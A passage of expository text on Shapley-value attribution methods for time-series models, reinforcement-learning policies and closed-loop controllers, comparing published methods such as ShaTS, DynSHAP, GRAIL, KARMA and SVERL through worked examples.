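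Each value in a time series also nearly determines the next. If a method fills a gap with values from another day, the series jumps at the edges of the gap, which the real system may never do. Suppose the slow plant's controller received ten readings, all equal to 1 in the case being explained and all equal to 0 in the background window. Marginal sampling then mixes 1s and 0s for every coalition except the empty one and the full one, so 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions give the controller a window that never occurs.

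Every time-series method must define its players, which may be single measurements, moments, stretches of time or whole sensors. It must also define a filler, the values that replace players outside the coalition. These choices are independent, and several methods improve the definition of players without changing the filler.

### Larger players

TimeSHAP, a 2021 method for networks that process a sequence step by step, can treat all the measurements at one time step as a single player. WindowSHAP does the same for a run of consecutive steps. Both reduce the number of players, but Kim and Park (2026) argue in *GroupSegment-SHAP* that neither can show that two particular sensors mattered together during one period of time.

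*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lets the user group measurements by moment, by sensor or by industrial process before computing Shapley values. The paper tests this on data from a small working water-treatment plant subjected to 36 deliberate cyberattacks. A neural network flagged ten-second windows that looked like attacks. The plant has 44 active sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) in six processes, so ShaTS needed 44 players when grouping by sensor, or six when grouping by process, instead of 690.

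The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS gave the most importance to the attacked device in 14 of those 21 cases and to the attacked process in 19. KernelSHAP, run on single measurements and then added up for each device or process, identified the right device in 6 cases and the right process in 8. In an attack on the sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the importance and KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%.

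Part of this improvement may come from interactions, since a group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values when those members interact with players outside the group. Sampling error may also have contributed. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 coalitions, while ShaTS sampled up to 880 coalitions for each of its 44 values. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The filler cannot explain the improvement, because both methods drew missing values from the same 500 background windows.

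The scoring also assumes that the network detects an attack through the attacked device. When attackers tampered with the valve MV101, ShaTS ranked the water-level sensor LIT101 first. The scoring counted this as an error, but the network may have been relying on the water level, which the valve affects.

GroupSegment-SHAP derives its groups from the data by measuring how strongly each pair of variables is related, including in nonlinear ways, and clustering strongly related variables together. For each cluster, it then cuts the window into segments at points where the distribution of values changes noticeably. A player is one cluster of variables during one segment. On data from electricity transformers, this reduces 896 measurements to about 24 players.

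Kim and Park compared GroupSegment-SHAP with five other versions of SHAP by replacing the highest-ranked measurements with averages and recording how much the model's error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP did best on all four real datasets. On the transformer data it scored 25.86, compared with 23.25 when it used fixed-length segments. Without the clusters, data-driven segments scored 18.15 and fixed-length ones 20.79, so the data-driven segments helped only in combination with the clusters. The method also recovered planted patterns in synthetic data better than its competitors, but Kim and Park acknowledge that those patterns had the same shape as its players.

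### Groups still need a filler

GroupSegment-SHAP replaces each missing measurement with the variable's average, which can produce impossible combinations of values. In Kim and Park's stock-market model, the clustering puts the S&P 500's opening, lowest and closing prices for the day in one group and its highest price in another. If only the highest price is missing, the model receives an average high together with the day's actual low. When the index is well above its average, the substituted high is below the actual low.

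ShaTS fills each gap with data from a real background window, so a missing sensor's readings are at least a sequence that once occurred. They can still contradict the other sensors' readings, for instance by showing no flow through a pump that is running.

Whether such contradictions affect the attributions depends on where the boundaries between players fall. The controller $g$, for example, outputs the current reading plus ten times its change since the previous one. Suppose it receives a window of ten readings. If the players are the first five readings and the last five, the two readings that $g$ uses always come from the same source. The later block then gets 1/2 and the earlier one gets 0, which is sensible. If the players are the first nine readings and the last one, the boundary separates those two readings, and the attributions are −5 and 5.5, just as they were without grouping.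 Someone who does not know the model's formula cannot tell which boundaries avoid this problem.

### Filling gaps from the past

Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, change the filler. They explain models that predict a patient's chances of survival from a series of medical visits, and their players are single variables in single periods. A version called Temporal DynSHAP uses regressions on background patients to estimate how each variable $f$ depends on all the variables in the previous period:

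$$x_f^{(t)}=\mathbf{w}_{t,f}^{\top}\mathbf{x}^{(t-1)}+b_{t,f}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The software goes through the periods in order, keeps the known values and draws each missing one from this equation. For the first period, it draws missing values from the background data, independently of the known ones.

This procedure is causal sampling with a graph in which each period causes the next, although Anokhina and colleagues call it conditional sampling. It draws values only forwards in time, so a known late value does not affect the draw for a missing early one.

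The researchers simulated 2,000 patients, with one influential measurement that changed slowly, and trained two kinds of neural network on the data, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. On DySurv, Temporal DynSHAP had a typical error of 0.0032, half the marginal method's 0.0064. On Dynamic-DeepHit, its error was 0.0273, twice the marginal method's 0.0135 and about the same as that of random numbers. The benchmark also used forward draws, with the true probabilities in place of estimated ones. This should have favoured Temporal DynSHAP, so its failure on Dynamic-DeepHit is more informative than its success on DySurv.

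The fitted equation can also add links that do not exist. On data whose values were all independent, the marginal estimates matched the exact answer almost perfectly, while Temporal DynSHAP had an error of about 0.05.

Nobody knows the correct attributions for real patients. On records of people with a chronic liver disease, marginal sampling gave nearly all the credit in Dynamic-DeepHit to the latest visit. Temporal DynSHAP, which also counts the indirect effects of early measurements, gave earlier visits more credit than marginal sampling did. Anokhina and colleagues suspect that marginal sampling overrates recent values. However, Dynamic-DeepHit feeds the latest measurements directly into its final layers, so it may well rely on them most.

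Another possible filler is the forecasting model itself. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, have the model forecast any missing past value one step ahead. They then credit each lag, meaning the value a given number of steps back, with the accuracy it adds over a test period. One of their simulated series follows the rule

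$$y_t=0.4\,y_{t-1}-0.5\,y_{t-3}+\varepsilon_t$$

For both a classical forecasting model and a neural network, most of the credit went to lags 1 and 3 and little to lag 2, which has no direct effect. This was an easy test, because the rule implies a correlation of only about −0.04 between lag 2 and the value to be forecast. Even a method that credited lags for correlation alone would have given lag 2 almost nothing. A better test would use a lag that is strongly correlated with the outcome but absent from the rule.

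### Generating a missing stretch

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fills gaps with newly generated signal. Its players are regions that a specialist would recognise, such as the named waves of a heartbeat, and can also include the patient's age and sex. A few features, such as level, trend and peak height, describe each region. When a region is missing, the software draws features for it from reference recordings, which are normal by default. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of random curves, then generates a stretch that has those features and joins the signal on either side.

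GRAIL reports Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which each region's features join consecutively. The credits for a region's features then add up to the credit for the region.

The generated stretches remove the jumps but do not preserve the wider coupling between regions, because GRAIL draws the features of a missing region without regard to the other regions. Menadjiev and colleagues also tried drawing missing features from their distribution given the known ones, but the attributions of whole regions did not change. Those draws took account only of other features in the same region. A region's total credit depends only on coalitions in which the region is entirely known or entirely missing, so there were never any known features in the region to condition on when drawing missing ones. In effect, GRAIL computes marginal values for regions and smooths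 the joins between them.

GRAIL's results depend on how the evaluators remove regions. On ECG data, GRAIL's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's responses when GRAIL's own generator replaced the regions, and the best of twelve other methods reached 0.66. With a conventional filler, GRAIL reached 0.37 and a version of WindowSHAP reached 0.52. A reimplementation of GroupSegment-SHAP, which won all of Kim and Park's comparisons, reached only 0.45 with GRAIL's generator and 0.34 with the conventional filler.

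High scores also do not prove that the generated signal is realistic. If the signal were realistic, a tenth of real values would fall below the generator's 10th percentile, half below its 50th, and so on. Menadjiev and colleagues found that the largest gap between the expected and actual shares ranged from 23 to 40 percentage points across datasets, and that the generator was badly calibrated on the datasets where GRAIL scored best.

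Including age and sex showed that age had a larger average attribution (1.66) than any region of the ECG in a task that involved detecting a thickened heart muscle. A method that divided credit only among moments could not have shown this.

### The exact answer for a linear forecast

Villani and colleagues derive exact Shapley values for autoregressive models, which forecast a series as a weighted sum of its past values. The formula is the one already given for linear models, with past values as the features. Each value's attribution is its weight times its difference from its filler. If the last three values of the series that Cardenas and colleagues simulated are each 1 above their fillers, the attributions are 0.4, 0 and −0.5.

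The formula holds only if the filler does not depend on the known values. Villani and colleagues give a similar formula for moving-average models, which forecast from past errors, but their proof is unreliable because they treat each error as the difference between two successive values.

### Three models with two inputs

The formula offers a check on a much broader claim. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard attribution methods cannot in general recover which past values a forecasting model depends on. It tests them on three models with an earlier input $x_e$ and a later input $x_l$:

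$$f_1=\beta x_l,\qquad f_2=\beta x_l+\gamma x_e,\qquad f_3=\beta x_l+\gamma(x_l-\delta x_e)$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the later value is $\delta$ times the earlier one plus random noise. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so the bracketed term is zero and $f_3$ gives the same output as $f_1$ on every input that occurs. With $\beta=\delta=1$ and $\gamma=10$, $f_3$ is the controller $g$.

The paper sets two conditions for a good explanation:

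- **On-manifold evaluation.** Models that agree on every input that occurs must get the same attributions.
- **Conditional separation.** An input must get zero if it provides no further information about the output once all the other inputs are known.

According to the paper, the earlier value should therefore score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and more than zero for $f_2$. The paper tested KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP, ShapTime (another adaptation of SHAP), and TS-MULE (an adaptation of LIME to time series). The table gives the earlier value's score.

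| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

All four methods fail on $f_3$. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP choose fillers without regard to the known value, so they run the model on pairs where the bracket is no longer zero. The exact formula also predicts the size of KernelSHAP's error. The paper's scores for gradient-based methods imply that the earlier value had a coefficient of 0.5 in $f_2$ and −0.25 in $f_3$, and differed from its baseline by about 0.8 on average. Multiplying the size of each coefficient by 0.8 gives average scores of 0.40 and 0.20, close to KernelSHAP's 0.42 and 0.20.

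ShapTime and TS-MULE also fail on $f_1$, which does not use the earlier value. According to the paper, the earlier value influences the later one, and these methods count this indirect influence as direct. That may be true of ShapTime, although the paper does not derive its score of 1.27. TS-MULE's score of 0.01 could just be sampling error.

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which use more realistic fillers, correctly gave the earlier value a score of zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$. But FIT and WinIT also gave it zero for $f_2$, where it matters. Dynamask gave it 0.01 for $f_2$. The paper counts this as a success, although it counts the same score as a failure for TS-MULE on $f_1$.

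### A proof narrower than its title

The paper's proof about "marginal" methods concerns a score that measures how far the expected output moves when someone learns one input and nothing else:

$$\Phi_e=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_e]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\,\bigr|\Bigr]$$

This score is positive for $f_1$ because the earlier value helps predict the later one. If $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$, the score is the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$, so it does not show whether a model uses the earlier value.

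Despite the word "marginal", this score is computed by inferring the missing input from the known one, as in conditional sampling. It covers only the case where the earlier value is added first. Conditional Shapley values also include what the earlier value adds once the later one is known, which is zero for $f_1$ but not for $f_2$. If the inputs are normally distributed, this difference is enough to give the two functions different conditional Shapley values.

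The paper nevertheless extends its conclusion to SHAP in general, stating that marginal and conditional Shapley values both give credit to the unused input of a model like $f_1$. This is true of conditional values, as the two-reading controller showed, but false for marginal values, which are zero for that input according to both the exact formula and the paper's own KernelSHAP result. The experiments do establish that marginal filling fails on $f_3$. Two-input linear models are enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it happens in practice.

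The conditions cause problems when coupling is perfect. If the later value is exactly $\delta$ times the earlier one, each determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. Conditional separation then requires zero for both, although the paper still treats the later value as a direct influence on $f_3$. In the two-reading controller, both readings would have to get zero, but efficiency requires them to share 1/2, so no Shapley value can meet both requirements. Conditional separation is a reasonable test for a direct link between an input and the output, but it is not a rule for dividing credit.

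*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* recommends replacing the single score per input with a table of links, indexed by source variable, target variable and lag. It does not specify how to calculate entries that meet both conditions.

### Transition probabilities instead of Shapley values

*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) introduces KARMA, a related method that calculates such links from a simplified copy of the model. KARMA sorts each variable's values into a few bins, such as low, medium and high. It then looks for the shortest recent history that nearly reproduces the model's forecasts when a fixed sequence replaces everything older.

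For each such history, KARMA estimates the probability that the model's next forecast will fall in each bin. These are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on a fixed number of recent states. An engineer could see from them, for example, that the model usually forecasts a high value after two low readings and a high one. To measure the influence of a past value, KARMA replaces it with each bin and calculates how much the original forecast probabilities differ from their average over those replacements.

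Tunyi tested the method on five simulated linear systems with known coefficients. It ranked past values at least as accurately as TimeSHAP and WinIT did. With six variables, its agreement with the true ranking was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.72. With eight variables, it scored 0.77 and the next best scored 0.76, and KARMA missed 29% of the true links.

Tunyi used three types of neural network on each real dataset. KARMA ranked first or tied for first on all three networks for electrical transformer temperatures, but on only one for Beijing air pollution. No method scored above 0.06 on exchange rates, perhaps because these rates are so close to random that the networks had learned little from the past.

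Tunyi describes values older than the chosen history as having mathematically zero influence. The method's test shows only that replacing those values changes the forecasts by less than a set tolerance on average, so a model whose forecasts change sharply in response to an old value in rare cases could still pass.

KARMA can also produce impossible inputs, because replacing one past value with every bin can create histories that the system never goes through. The method still needs a forecast for each of them. With three bins, four variables and three steps, there are 531,441 possible histories, far more than most datasets could cover. Tunyi recommends reporting how often each history occurred, so that users can see which probabilities rest on little data.

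## A policy that shapes its own inputs

A model that forecasts the weather has no effect on tomorrow's temperature, but a controller affects its own next reading. A simple plant shows what this feedback adds to ordinary correlation. Let $x(t)$ be how far the pressure is from its target at step $t$, and let $u(t)$ be the controller's action:

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)+\varepsilon(t),\qquad u(t)=-k\,x(t)$$

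Here $a$ is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after one step without control, $b$ is the strength of the action's effect, and $k$ is how strongly the controller reacts. The noise $\varepsilon(t)$ averages zero and is independent from step to step. Substituting the action into the first equation gives

$$x(t+1)=(a-bk)\,x(t)+\varepsilon(t)$$

The correlation between successive readings is therefore $a-bk$, as long as this lies between −1 and 1. For the same plant, with $a=0.9$ and $b=1$, the correlation is 0.1 under a strong controller ($k=0.8$) and 0.8 under a weak one ($k=0.1$).

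### The background distribution depends on the policy

In the bike-rental data, season and temperature are correlated whichever model predicts the rentals. In a closed loop, changing the model changes the correlation, and this can change the attributions. Suppose the controller also receives the previous reading but ignores it. Under conditional sampling, the previous reading adds $-k(a-bk)\,x(t-1)$ to the expected action if it joins before the current reading and nothing if it joins after. When the two readings are equal, the previous reading's share of the attribution is $(a-bk)/2$, which is 5% for the strong controller and 40% for the weak one, though neither uses it.

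Using old data can distort the explanation. In the same calculation, if an engineer replaces the weak controller with the strong one but explains the new controller using the old log, the previous reading gets 40% of the credit instead of 5%.

Marginal sampling gives the previous reading an attribution of zero in both cases. But marginal values can also depend on the policy, because the controller affects how widely the readings vary. Their standard deviation is about 1.0 times that of the noise under the strong controller and 1.7 times under the weak one. For a nonlinear policy, such as one that opens a relief valve above a certain pressure, this difference in spread changes the average output, which is the baseline for all the attributions.

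### Copying the last action

Feedback also makes some inputs interchangeable. Because $u(t-1)=-k\,x(t-1)$, the controller's last action and the reading it was based on carry the same information. This is a problem in imitation learning, where a model learns a task from recordings of an expert.

Suppose the weak controller is the expert and has two imitators, a copier and a delayed controller. The copier outputs 0.8 times its own previous action, and the delayed controller outputs −0.08 times the previous reading. Their outputs are identical throughout the expert's recordings, and each accounts for 64% of the variance in the expert's actions.

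The two controllers behave very differently in operation. The delayed controller still responds to the plant, one step late, and the variance of the readings is 3.3 times that of the noise, compared with 2.8 under the expert. The copier only repeats its own last action, made smaller at each step, so the variance rises to 5.3 times that of the noise, as it would with no controller.

As with the two-reading controller, conditional Shapley values computed from the expert's recordings split the credit equally between the inputs for both imitators, while marginal values credit only the input each imitator uses.

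Neural networks make the copier's mistake too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well but drives badly, while a network trained on images without the dashboard drives well. Such mistakes arise because the previous situation and action influence all of the imitator's inputs, so an input that the expert ignored can still predict what the expert did.

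De Haan and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The imitator then predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a network that received the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one that did not. In simulation, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though both counts varied widely.

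Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the "copycat problem" and reduced it by training networks to discard excess information about the previous action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that the diffusion policies it studied, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, instead made too little use of the past. Their actions were less predictable from earlier actions than the demonstrators' were.

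Misleading correlations are still a problem. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between attempts. To help it keep track, they also trained its network to predict how many buttons it had already pressed. This improved the network's count on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own rollouts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They blame the recordings, which cover only a small fraction of the histories a robot's own mistakes can produce.

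Researchers disagree about some of the remedies. Mark and colleagues found that training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it was harmful, while *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that freezing helped on most tasks. Less controversially, Shapley values computed on an expert's recordings describe the imitator in situations where it may work well, and can miss the inputs that mislead it when it acts on its own.

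### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single choice of action. Even an explanation of one choice can concern the choice itself, its consequences or a forecast of those consequences. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework, SVERL, to keep these apart. The extended version of 2025 defines three targets:

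- **Behaviour** is the probability that the policy takes a particular action.
- **Outcome** is the return, meaning the total future reward, that the policy can actually expect.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

Each target has its own characteristic function. Let $\pi(u\mid x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $u$ in state $x$, and let $p^\pi$ be its steady-state distribution, which gives how often the policy encounters each state in the long run. The function for behaviour is

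$$v_{\text{beh}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p^\pi}\bigl[\pi(u\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

This is conditional sampling with the policy's own experience as the background. Beechey and colleagues justify it by asking how a policy that saw only the features in $S$ could best imitate the original. The formula gives the imitator whose action probabilities have the smallest average squared difference from the original's, over the states the original visits. Any remaining difference shows how much the missing features matter.

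They rejected two older options. One was retraining the policy for each coalition, but a retrained policy might not resemble the original at all, especially if the original was not optimal. The other was filling in a fixed value, but the original policy never learned what a special code for a missing feature means.

Beechey and colleagues also prefer conditional sampling to marginal sampling, which can produce impossible states. Marginal sampling gives unused features a value of zero, but Beechey and colleagues see little advantage in this because neural networks use nearly every input to some degree. This argument is weak because the two methods can still disagree about features that the network barely uses. Such a feature usually gets a tiny marginal value but can get a large conditional one.

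For outcomes, the policy acts on partial information in the state $x$ being explained and on full information everywhere else:

$$v_{\text{out}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G\,\big|\,\text{start in }x,\ \text{use } v_{\text{beh}}(S)\text{ in }x\text{ and }\pi\text{ elsewhere}\bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the return, and "use $v_{\text{beh}}(S)$" means choosing each action with the probability that the behaviour function gives it. Calculating $v_{\text{out}}$ requires rerunning the system after the altered choice, or an equivalent calculation. The prediction function has the same form as the behaviour function, with an estimate of the return, $\hat V(X)$, in place of the action probability.

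### Two road signs

The 2025 paper illustrates the three targets with a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip.

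The car encounters each junction equally often, so the probability that it turns right is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Either the arrow's direction or the distance alone identifies the junction and therefore the turn. The two features thus have equal Shapley values, each half the change in this probability from learning either one.

| Junction and target | Nothing known | Either or both known | Value of each feature |
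|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First: actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second: actual return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the car turns right because of the sign, but the sign adds nothing to the return, since both routes are equally good. At the second, a random turn would take the car off the map half the time, so the sign is worth 5 points in total.

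The distance gets half the credit although the car ignores it, because SVERL uses conditional sampling. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the values for a car that chooses at random whenever it cannot see the arrow. Direction then gets 0.5 for the first turn and distance gets 0, the same values as under marginal sampling. At the second junction, direction gets all 5 points of the return.

SVERL's outcome values therefore describe a car that infers the hidden arrow from the distance. The actual program doesn't make this inference, so SVERL's values could understate the loss if the program could no longer see the arrow.

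### Why an estimate of the return does not explain the return

Many reinforcement-learning systems learn to estimate the return from each state, and several researchers have applied SHAP to this estimate to explain performance. Beechey and colleagues show that this can overstate or understate a feature's contribution. The estimate predicts the return of a policy that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the estimate does not change what the policy does, so the calculation leaves out the main way information affects performance, which is through the policy's actions.

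In one example, an agent on a small grid should always go north. Its return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. In the lower row, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5, because learning it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north and earn 8 whatever it knew about its position, so the coordinate contributes nothing to performance.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position and every feature gets zero credit, even when the agent must block a line of two to avoid losing. In that position, the outcome values correctly give the most credit to the opponent's two marks.

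A feature's values for the two targets can even have opposite signs. The 2025 paper describes a code-breaking game in which the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has a positive outcome value because it helps the agent choose its next guess, but a negative prediction value because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

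Outcome values can also be negative. In another small grid, an agent needs to go north from one state and east from the state beside it. If it observes only its row, it can't distinguish the two states and goes east too often. Its expected return is then 6.5, compared with 6.83 when it observes neither coordinate and 7 when it observes both. The row's Shapley value is −0.17.

Averaging over states does not always give a useful summary. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's average behaviour value and average prediction value are exactly zero under the steady-state distribution. Both measure deviations from an average over that same distribution, so the positive and negative deviations cancel. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the sign.

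### Information missing once or always

SVERL's outcome function hides a feature only in the state being explained. For a self-driving car, this isolates the contribution of one sign at one junction, but not how much the car needs a working camera. The 2023 paper also defines a "global" version that hides the feature in every state.

This choice changes the attributions in the road-sign example. Suppose the left-hand route from the first junction also has one more junction, where one turn reaches the destination and the other leads off the map. A car that never sees sign information then chooses at random twice, so its expected return from the first junction is $-1+4=3$ instead of 8. With either feature visible throughout, it still earns 8. Direction and distance therefore get 2.5 each at the first junction, compared with 0 under the original definition.

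In the linear plant, the difference is even larger. The cost at each step is the squared deviation from the target, and the strong controller takes its average action, zero, whenever its reading is missing. Losing one reading of $x$ adds about $0.81x^2$ to the total future cost, while losing the sensor permanently adds about 4.3 times the noise variance at every step.

The original definition also depends on how one describes the system. It hides features whenever the policy returns to the same state, which happens often on a small grid but almost never with continuous measurements. If the inputs include past readings, a hidden current reading reappears at the next step as the previous reading, so the policy can recover from losing it.

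The global version has a different weakness. A car that acts without information sometimes takes the left-hand route, which the original policy never uses. The steady-state distribution contains no signs from that route, so it can't reliably be used to fill in missing information there. Hiding information only once works for questions about a single decision, but an engineer deciding which sensor to duplicate needs the global version or a direct test of sensor failure.

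### Approximating the values

Computing exact SVERL values requires a sum over states for each of the $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. Explaining outcomes is harder, because it requires the return of a different policy for every pair of state and coalition. A code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states has 13,568 such pairs.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these calculations with neural networks in a method called FastSVERL. One network is trained to predict the original policy's action probabilities from a state with some features masked. Different states can look the same once masked, so the most accurate prediction it can make is the average of their action probabilities, which is the behaviour function. For outcomes, another network estimates the return for any combination of explained state and coalition. A final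 network learns to output the Shapley values directly, and a correction makes them add up to the required total.

In the game with 53 states, where exact answers are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with an attribution such as the road signs' 0.25. Errors also accumulated, since networks trained on other networks' output were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

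In a larger game, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about a million updates, roughly as many as with 24 features. This shows that the method runs at that size, but nobody can compute the exact values to check whether its results are accurate. A low training error for the final network shows only that it reproduces the approximations it learned from.

FastSVERL also provides evidence that explanations depend on the policy that generated the data. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the behaviour network on states from earlier in the agent's learning, its error was higher than with states from the final policy. Reweighting the old data narrowed the gap but did not close it. This may be because the weights compare how likely the old and new policies were to take the recorded action, but not how often each policy reaches the state.

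In another test, the explanation networks learned alongside the agent. Their error rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, because they still explained its previous policy. Updating them 10 or 50 times for every update of the agent kept the error fairly low.

A simpler variant replaces the network that estimates the behaviour function with one state, drawn at random each time. The change halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. The drawn states must match the known features, which is easy to arrange when states recur but hard when measurements are continuous. Beechey and Şimşek name the steady-state distribution of continuous systems as a key challenge, and industrial controllers are usually continuous systems.

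### SHAP on an industrial controller

Applied work often uses simpler methods. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to run three air compressors at a tool factory. Its inputs are the storage tank pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level, which reflects the policy's earlier actions. On a representative day of factory data, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

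They explained the policy with SHAP, using 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background. Pressure and the first forecast value usually received the most credit, and the compressor levels received little. In operation these inputs are tightly coupled, because the compressors raise the pressure and demand lowers it. Randomly sampled states may not reflect these links, so the attributions describe how the policy function responds to its inputs, but not necessarily how it behaves in the factory.

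Bezold and colleagues do not discuss another possible explanation for the low attributions for compressor levels. They explain the sum of the policy's outputs over all compressors, so if one compressor's level makes the policy shift work to another compressor, the sum stays the same and the level gets no credit for the shift. The network also has a memory of earlier inputs, which is not included as a player.

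The paper computes SHAP values along two artificial sequences to show how attributions change over time. One sequence varies demand at constant pressure, and the other varies pressure at constant demand. The paper calls these "closed-loop control trajectories", but the loop is open because the policy's actions don't affect its next input. In the factory, a rise in demand would lower the pressure unless the compressors responded, and the policy would then react to the new pressure as well as to the forecast. The sequences are still useful for checking that the policy reacts in sensible directions.

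Bezold and colleagues also examined a policy after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor highest. They call this ranking incorrect because a competent controller would rely on pressure. But a policy with so little training may in fact respond most to the compressor level. If so, SHAP described a poor policy accurately, and the implausible attribution was a reason to distrust the controller rather than the explanation.

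Using states that the policy visits avoids the problem of a random background but can hide what the policy would do elsewhere. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) adopted SVERL's conditional definition and collected states from 1,000 games for each policy. One policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every state it visited, so all its attributions were close to zero. These attributions are correct for the policy's observed behaviour, but they don't show whether it would act differently in a state it had not reached.

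Bezold and colleagues could have tested the effect of feedback in the simulator they had used to train their policy, where the pressure responds to the compressors. They could have computed SHAP values along an ordinary simulated day and used the states from such days as the background.

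## Re-running the system to attribute its outcome

SHAP values computed along a simulated day would still explain one action at a time. They would show how a pressure reading changed the next compressor setting, but not how that setting affected the pressure an hour later. Closed-loop attribution includes these later effects by re-running the system after each change, so that subsequent inputs and actions respond to it.

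Let $Y$ be the outcome of a rollout, such as the energy used or success at a task. The players can be inputs at particular times, or actions. The characteristic function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \text{ when the system starts again and every player outside } S \text{ is replaced}\,\bigr]$$

The average is over chance events in the system, and the usual Shapley formula divides $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ among the players. SVERL's outcome function is a special case in which the players are the features of a single state.

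When the players are inputs at many different times, those in the coalition take their values from the sensor readings in the new rollout. These may differ from the recorded values because earlier changes have altered the system's state. In most of the earlier methods, by contrast, known features keep their recorded values.

### One wrong reading

In the linear plant of the previous section, the effect of a change is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the sensor is wrong by $d$ at one step and correct afterwards. The controller's action changes by $kd$ in size, which moves the next pressure by the same amount. The controller then sees the displaced pressure and corrects it, so the deviation shrinks by the factor $a-k$ at each later step. The deviations add up to

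$$kd\,\bigl[1+(a-k)+(a-k)^2+\dots\bigr]=\frac{k}{1-a+k}\,d$$

With $a=0.9$, the two controllers compare as follows.

| Effect of the error | Strong controller ($k=0.8$) | Weak controller ($k=0.1$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the first action | $0.8d$ | $0.1d$ | 8 |
| Sum of later deviations | $0.89d$ | $0.5d$ | 1.8 |
| Average increase in summed squared deviation | $0.65d^2$ | $0.028d^2$ | 23 |

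The strong controller reacts eight times as much to the wrong reading, but it also corrects the resulting deviation quickly, while the weak controller's smaller deviation lasts longer. If deviations in the uncontrolled plant did not fade ($a=1$), the sum would be exactly $d$ for both controllers. An attribution based only on the first action would therefore misstate how much the error matters.

The last row shows that the result also depends on how the analyst chooses to measure the outcome. Squaring penalises one large deviation more than many small ones, so it makes the strong controller look far more vulnerable than the plain sum does.

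### Which inputs a robot needs, and when

The plant's equations make an actual rerun unnecessary. Robots rarely have such simple equations, so researchers use a simulator. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy, which is a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Its images come from an outside camera and a wrist camera, and it also receives measurements of the robot's own state. It chooses eight actions at a time before taking new inputs.

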